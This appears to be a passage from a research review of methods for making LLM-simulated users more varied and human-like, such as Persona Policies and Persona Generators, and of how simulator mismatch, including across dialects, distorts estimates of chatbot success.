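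Those similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed replies from 43 of the models and found that two replies to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, so a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can count as near-duplicates. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

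The metaphors show concentration more clearly than the embeddings do. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each reply compared time to, and a river was mentioned in 90.2% of replies from the 43 models and 80.5% of replies from 15 others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling these models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled the participation ratio, which measures the number of directions in which their replies varied, but the effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly (from 3.34 to 3.99).

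Most people might also choose the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three of the requests, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

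## Methods for widening a simulated population, and their effect on chatbot tests

Researchers have tried to widen simulated populations by searching for a better prompt, mixing several simulators or asking a model for a whole distribution. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 instead build variety into the simulated speakers by changing the personas, the examples in the prompt or the numbers inside the model. Some need hundreds of real conversations, while one needs almost no human data. Only one, Persona Policies, has been tested against real users in conversation.

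### How Persona Policies works

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives simulated users short instructions on how to communicate, called *Persona Policies*. The main test uses τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent for help with, for example, exchanging an order. The task fixes what the customer wants and knows. The added instructions might tell the customer to answer only one question at a time, or to leave the order number out of the first message.

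A Python program produces these instructions, and an automated search improves the program:

1. For each task, the program has a language model propose a set of customers and mark which behaviours each one shows. The first version lists four behaviours: terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous.
2. The model expands each proposal into 150 to 250 words of instructions, which the program adds to the simulator's usual prompt.
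3. Each simulated customer talks to the same AI agent.
4. The researchers compute 19 features of the customer's messages and compare them with those of real people.
5. A language model reads some of the best and worst conversations and writes a critique. Using the critique, another model edits the program, including its list of behaviours, and the cycle starts again.

Eight of the features describe style, such as words per turn and politeness. Three describe how customers give information, five how they express doubt and ask questions, and three how they react to errors. The real conversations came from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people played the customers in 165 such tasks.

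The search maximizes a weighted average:

score = w × coverage + (1 − w) × human-likeness

Human-likeness comes from a classifier trained to tell real customers from the unmodified simulator. It is the average probability that the classifier assigns to "real". To compute coverage, the researchers treat each customer's 19 features as a point. Let A be the average distance from a real customer to the nearest simulated one, B the average distance from a simulated customer to the nearest real one, and D the average distance between two real customers. Then

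coverage = 1 − (A + B) / (2 × D)

or 0 if the result is negative. If A is 60% of D and B is 20% of D, for example, coverage is 0.6. A rises when the simulated customers miss some kinds of people, and B rises when they behave like nobody in the human sample. The nearest-neighbour coverage that Xiao and colleagues used has no such penalty for unrealistic speakers.

### Scores on new retail tasks

The search ran for up to 70 rounds, and the sets grew from 5 to 10 customers. The table shows results on 40 retail tasks not used in the search, with an open Qwen model playing the customers.

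| | Conversations per task | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 3 | 0.953 | 0.614 |
| Base simulator | 1 | 0.107 | 0.046 |
| Personas from a single prompt | 10 | 0.291 | 0.100 |
| Program before the search | 10 | 0.356 | 0.017 |
| Program after the search | 10 | 0.784 | 0.602 |

Coverage rose from 0.046 with the base simulator's single customer to 0.602 with ten simulated customers, almost the same as for groups of three real people. But larger groups have an advantage, because each member has to stand in for fewer real customers. The base simulator's one customer has to stand in for all of them, which lowers its score. Comparing ten simulated customers with only three real people also overstates how well the method works. When the researchers compared sets of ten with groups of ten people, the simulated sets scored lower, at 0.609 against 0.694 for coding tasks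 and 0.533 against 0.700 for general chat. On the coding tasks, even the base simulator scored 0.574.

Size doesn't explain the improvement over ordinary persona prompts, though. Those sets also had ten customers, and their coverage was 0.100 or less.

A more serious limitation is that the search directly optimized coverage and human-likeness, the same measures used in the tests. New tasks test whether the program works beyond the tasks it was built on, but the customers could still differ from people in ways the 19 features miss. The classifier can also easily mistake simulated users for people, because it learned to separate people only from the base simulator. In general chat, simulated users scored 0.990 for human-likeness and real users scored 0.989. But when the researchers compared average features, the simulated users scored 49.7 out of 100 for similarity to people, while a separate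 group of real users scored 81.4.

The researchers repeated the whole search with sentence embeddings in place of the 19 features. Human-likeness rose from 0.01 to 0.70, but coverage rose only from 0.46 to 0.56. They had to drop B from the coverage formula because no simulator overlapped with the real customers in the embeddings. The repeat shows that the search can improve a different score, but not whether customers optimized on one score also look human on the other.

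In another run, the search started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers and reached slightly higher scores than before (0.84 for human-likeness and 0.70 for coverage). The researchers conclude that the search derives impatience and distrust from the data. This is only partly convincing, because the critique instructions, which they left unchanged, list a lack of "realistic friction" as a fault to look for.

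### Judgments by people

The search did not use people's judgments, so they are better evidence of realism. Sixteen participants read retail conversations and labeled each customer human, bot or unsure. They judged the Persona Policies customers human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the base simulator's customers. The simulated customers in this test were played by DeepSeek-V3.1, whose coverage had risen from 0.132 to 0.608.

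The advantage of Persona Policies over the base simulator is clear. Its apparent tie with real customers is less certain, because the reported percentages and test result imply only about 50 judgments of the Persona Policies customers. If the real customers received a similar number, the test could have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points.

Judging one conversation at a time also can't reveal a lack of variety, because ten copies of one convincing customer would score as well as ten different convincing customers. The best evidence of variety therefore still comes from the features. In one comparison, their distributions overlapped with the human ones by 79% on average, up from 56%. The simulated customers' turns fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human 9.2, but their first messages became too short, at 13 words compared with 20 for people.

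### Personas with examples of human writing

Mixture of Personas puts a piece of human writing in each prompt. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it on film reviews, restaurant reviews and news articles in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*. They sorted human texts into 100 clusters and had a model summarize each cluster as a persona. To generate a text, a program draws a persona at random, then one of 1,000 human examples, and gives both to the model. The probabilities of the draws depend on the subject. A small network learns these probabilities by making the real texts as probable as possible, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

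On news articles, the distance between the generated and human texts fell to 0.951, compared with 1.980 for the best competing method. This distance, called FID, compares the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings. With personas but no examples, it was 3.694, slightly worse than the 3.535 of a plain prompt with no persona. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human examples. They also make the result harder to interpret, because a program that returned the examples unchanged would get a very good score. Because each generated text stands alone, the experiment doesn't show whether a simulated writer would remain the same from one text to the next.

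### Changing the model's internal representations

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* that a persona prompt loses its influence as the text passes through the network. Their method adds the persona's attributes directly to the network's hidden states. For an attribute such as being married, they had the model answer questions as married people, averaged its hidden states, and subtracted the average over all marital statuses. Adding this difference to the hidden states as the model answers pushes its answers towards those of a married person. The method also adds random noise, translates each prompt into one of five languages chosen at random, and adds numbers learned from text in that language.

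On 259 questions from the World Values Survey, a method that uses the models' hidden states gave a KL divergence from the human answers of 0.40 to 0.58 across the four models tested, compared with 0.81 to 1.22 for persona prompts. Prompts with background stories achieved much of this improvement without access to the hidden states, with a divergence of 0.63 to 0.72.

Some of the added variety has little to do with the people being simulated. The method draws new noise for every token, so the noise varies a respondent's answers without giving the respondent a lasting character. Removing the noise raised one Qwen model's divergence from 0.48 to 0.72. The method also chooses a language at random, regardless of where the respondent lives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared only the totals for each question, not individual answers. They chose where in the network to add each attribute by testing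 which position best matched human answers, and they don't describe a separate survey for that step.

### Stable differences between respondents

Latent-predisposition personas are meant to create differences between simulated respondents that random noise doesn't. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that with ordinary demographic personas, answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among Americans. Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and life stories reduced these correlations mainly by making answers random. People who took a survey twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of questions. With one Qwen model, respondents simulated using these methods did so on 14.9% to 18.1%.

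Bang and colleagues instead give each respondent three randomly drawn characteristics that stay fixed: interest in politics, the importance of six values, and departures from their party's line on particular issues. Respondents who follow politics less have more of these departures. A second step raises the probability of each respondent's most likely answers, which has the same effect on a multiple-choice question as lowering the temperature to 0.15. A third step adjusts the totals within each party to match published survey figures.

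Random answering can look like an improvement, so Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same test-retest reliability, 90% of the human level. The new method's error in the correlations between answers was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second human sample. At roughly human reliability, plain demographic personas had an error of 2.51. The new method did best in all six combinations of three surveys and two open models.

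Replacing the political characteristics with random hobbies and routines gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts alone don't explain the gain. A statistical version applied the characteristics to the demographic personas' answers without showing the characteristics to the model. It did nearly as well as the full method with Qwen (1.74) but not with Gemma (2.46 against 1.70). Settings chosen for one model may work badly for another. Gemma's respondents switched sides on only 0.4% of questions, far less often than people do. With GPT-6.1-Sol, where the second step was unavailable, the method did worse than a competitor when both used party-level figures, with an error of 2.22 against 1.91.

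The researchers also tested how respondents react to a news story that frames an issue in a particular way, such as presenting public spending as a response to crime. The story shifted people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.64 for Qwen's demographic personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new personas, which still reacted about four to five times as strongly as people did.

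### Covering possible people

For stress tests, the right proportions may matter less than including every kind of user. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search like the one behind Persona Policies, but scores populations without human data. A population of 25 personas scores well when its answers to a questionnaire cover the whole range of possible answers. The search used 40 questionnaires written by a language model, and the researchers tested the result on 10 others.

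In a comparison with 1,000 people who had taken the Big Five personality test, 100 new personas covered 62.9% of the human range. A prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity covered 54.1%, personas based on American census-style statistics covered 51.5%, and personas consisting only of a name covered 28.1%. About 98% of the new personas lay within the human range, so the extra spread was mostly realistic. The search had not used these people's answers, but the subject was not entirely new, because the Big Five test was one of four examples from which the model learned to write the questionnaires.

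An even spread over all possible answers doesn't show how common each kind of user is. Paglieri and colleagues suggest selecting from the population afterwards to match known proportions, which would require human data. In a simulated argument after a car crash, the new personas expressed frustration while ordinary ones stayed polite, but the researchers had no human arguments for comparison.

### Data, changes and tests

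| Method | Human data | What it changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Policies | Real conversations of the same kind | Instructions on how to communicate | Customer service, coding, general chat |
| Mixture of Personas | Thousands of texts, without information on who wrote them | Persona and example in each prompt | Reviews, news |
| Parametric Social Identity Injection | Respondents' profiles and text in five languages | Hidden states, language of the prompt | World Values Survey |
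| Latent-predisposition personas | Published survey totals, plus individual answers to one survey to choose the settings | Personas and answer probabilities | Three American political surveys |
| Persona Generators | None in the search | The program that writes the personas | Questionnaires, jokes, an argument |

A developer with no conversations from real users could use Persona Generators to look for failures, but not to estimate how often they will occur. Persona Policies comes closer to such an estimate, but it needs real conversations, which simulated users are meant to replace. It is therefore worthwhile mainly if a few hundred of these conversations can support many later tests. The two methods that change hidden states or raise answer probabilities also require a kind of access to models that companies often don't provide.

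### Errors in estimated success

A poor match between simulated and real users can mislead developers about how well a chatbot works. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave the same retail tasks to simulated and real customers, with GPT-4o as the agent each time. Changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

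To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of six success levels, from no successful runs to five. About 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each tried four of these 18 tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. The error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers across the six levels.

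| Age of American participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Error, Standard American English | Error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent succeeds with simulated customers 50% of the time on average. That rate is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. In the other countries, where all participants were aged 18 to 34,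 the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations in India (with an error of 18.9 points), 43.5% in Kenya (15.6 points) and 43.7% in Nigeria (17.6 points). Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

For Americans as a whole, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations and the error was 15.1 points. The simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and the moderate ones too easy. On tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where three of five had succeeded, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

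Part of this error comes from how the tasks were selected. A task that fails five times in a row has often just been unlucky. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, such tasks would succeed 14% of the time in new runs with the same simulator, and the average error over the six levels would be about 9 points even if people and the simulation didn't differ. Running the selected tasks again would have removed this problem. The selection effect doesn't affect the comparison between dialects, since every group was compared with the same simulated figures.

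Zhou, Sun and colleagues provide a human baseline for a similar measure. The error between groups of real people was 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 to 22.0 for the 16 simulators in their main results. The best simulator therefore estimated success nearly as well as another group of people did, even though its customers wrote very differently from real ones. Simulated customers were generally too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, which tended to inflate success rates. They also judged quality poorly, with GPT-5.1 overestimating people's ratings of how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale.

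The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the human failures, the user was responsible. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would focus on the agent's mistakes and might overlook its difficulty with vague or incomplete requests. However, some of the human errors may come from the experiment itself, because participants had to follow a script about somebody else's order and could misread it in ways that a real customer, who has no script, could not.

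Simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their turns and real ones in 19.9%. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced some of the largest errors in estimated success. This correction is easy to make, but choosing which way to adjust the prompt again requires human results.

### Training on more varied users

More varied users could also help a chatbot learn. Persona Policies fine-tuned two copies of the Gemma 4 agent on equal amounts of successful customer-service conversations. One copy's conversations all came from the base simulator, while the other's also included Persona Policies customers. In retail tasks with four kinds of difficult simulated customer, the copy trained on the mixture succeeded in 25.0% of conversations and the other in 21.3%. With 40 tasks for each kind of customer, the difference is only six conversations out of 160, five of them with customers who acted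 confused.

The researchers then tested both agents with people. Thirty-six participants completed 239 chats without knowing which agent they had.

| | Trained on base simulator | Trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The reported 23% gain in success is a relative increase, equal to 6.9 percentage points. Treating the chats as independent gives a 95% interval from about −5 to 19 points, so the totals alone don't establish an improvement. Within tasks, the second agent's odds of success were about twice the first's, compared with 1.4 times in the totals. Unwanted actions also fell, which is consistent with an improvement.

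The live study provides evidence of practical value that the 19 features and the human judgments cannot. But it compares two trained agents, not two populations of users. The second agent might have improved because its customers were more difficult, whether or not they varied as people do. Training a third agent with a few hand-written impatient or confused customers would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of human-like variation.

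Varied users also complicate training by trial and error, in which a chatbot learns by comparing how well several conversations went. The chatbot may get a lower reward with an impatient user than with a patient one, even when its replies are equally good. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore uses the same persona within each group of conversations being compared and varies it only between groups.

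### Checks on held-out data

The first check on a claimed improvement is to test it on new people as well as new tasks. If one person's conversations appear in both the training and test data, a simulator can do well by imitating that person. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* avoids this in its WildChat test by putting all of a user's conversations in either the training data or the test data.

Simulators find it harder to imitate people in a new kind of task. Humanlm-opinion, a simulator trained to imitate users, was among the closest to real users in the coding conversations that Mehri and colleagues studied. But in customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave it 46.9 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, the lowest of the 16 simulators in their main results, where the highest score was 76.0.

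The test should also include a measure that was not used to build the method. For Persona Policies, this could be the behaviour clusters that Mehri and colleagues used. Judges could also read ten conversations at once and estimate how many different people took part, which would detect repetition that judges miss when they assess conversations one at a time. The simulated population should be compared with a new, equally large group of real people, using texts of the same length.

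Each simulated person should then return for a second conversation on another task. The Persona Policies results don't include this check, because the program generates new customers for every task. Mehri and colleagues came closer with a small model trained to describe how a user behaves. Its descriptions improved simulations of the same users on tasks new to the model, and made users easier to tell apart.

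Finally, a method for testing chatbots should predict how several chatbots it has not already used perform with real people, including speakers of different dialects. Persona Policies used Gemma 4 as the agent in both the search and the training experiment, and *Lost in Simulation* tested only GPT-4o. Neither study can therefore show whether simulated users would at least identify the better of two unfamiliar chatbots.
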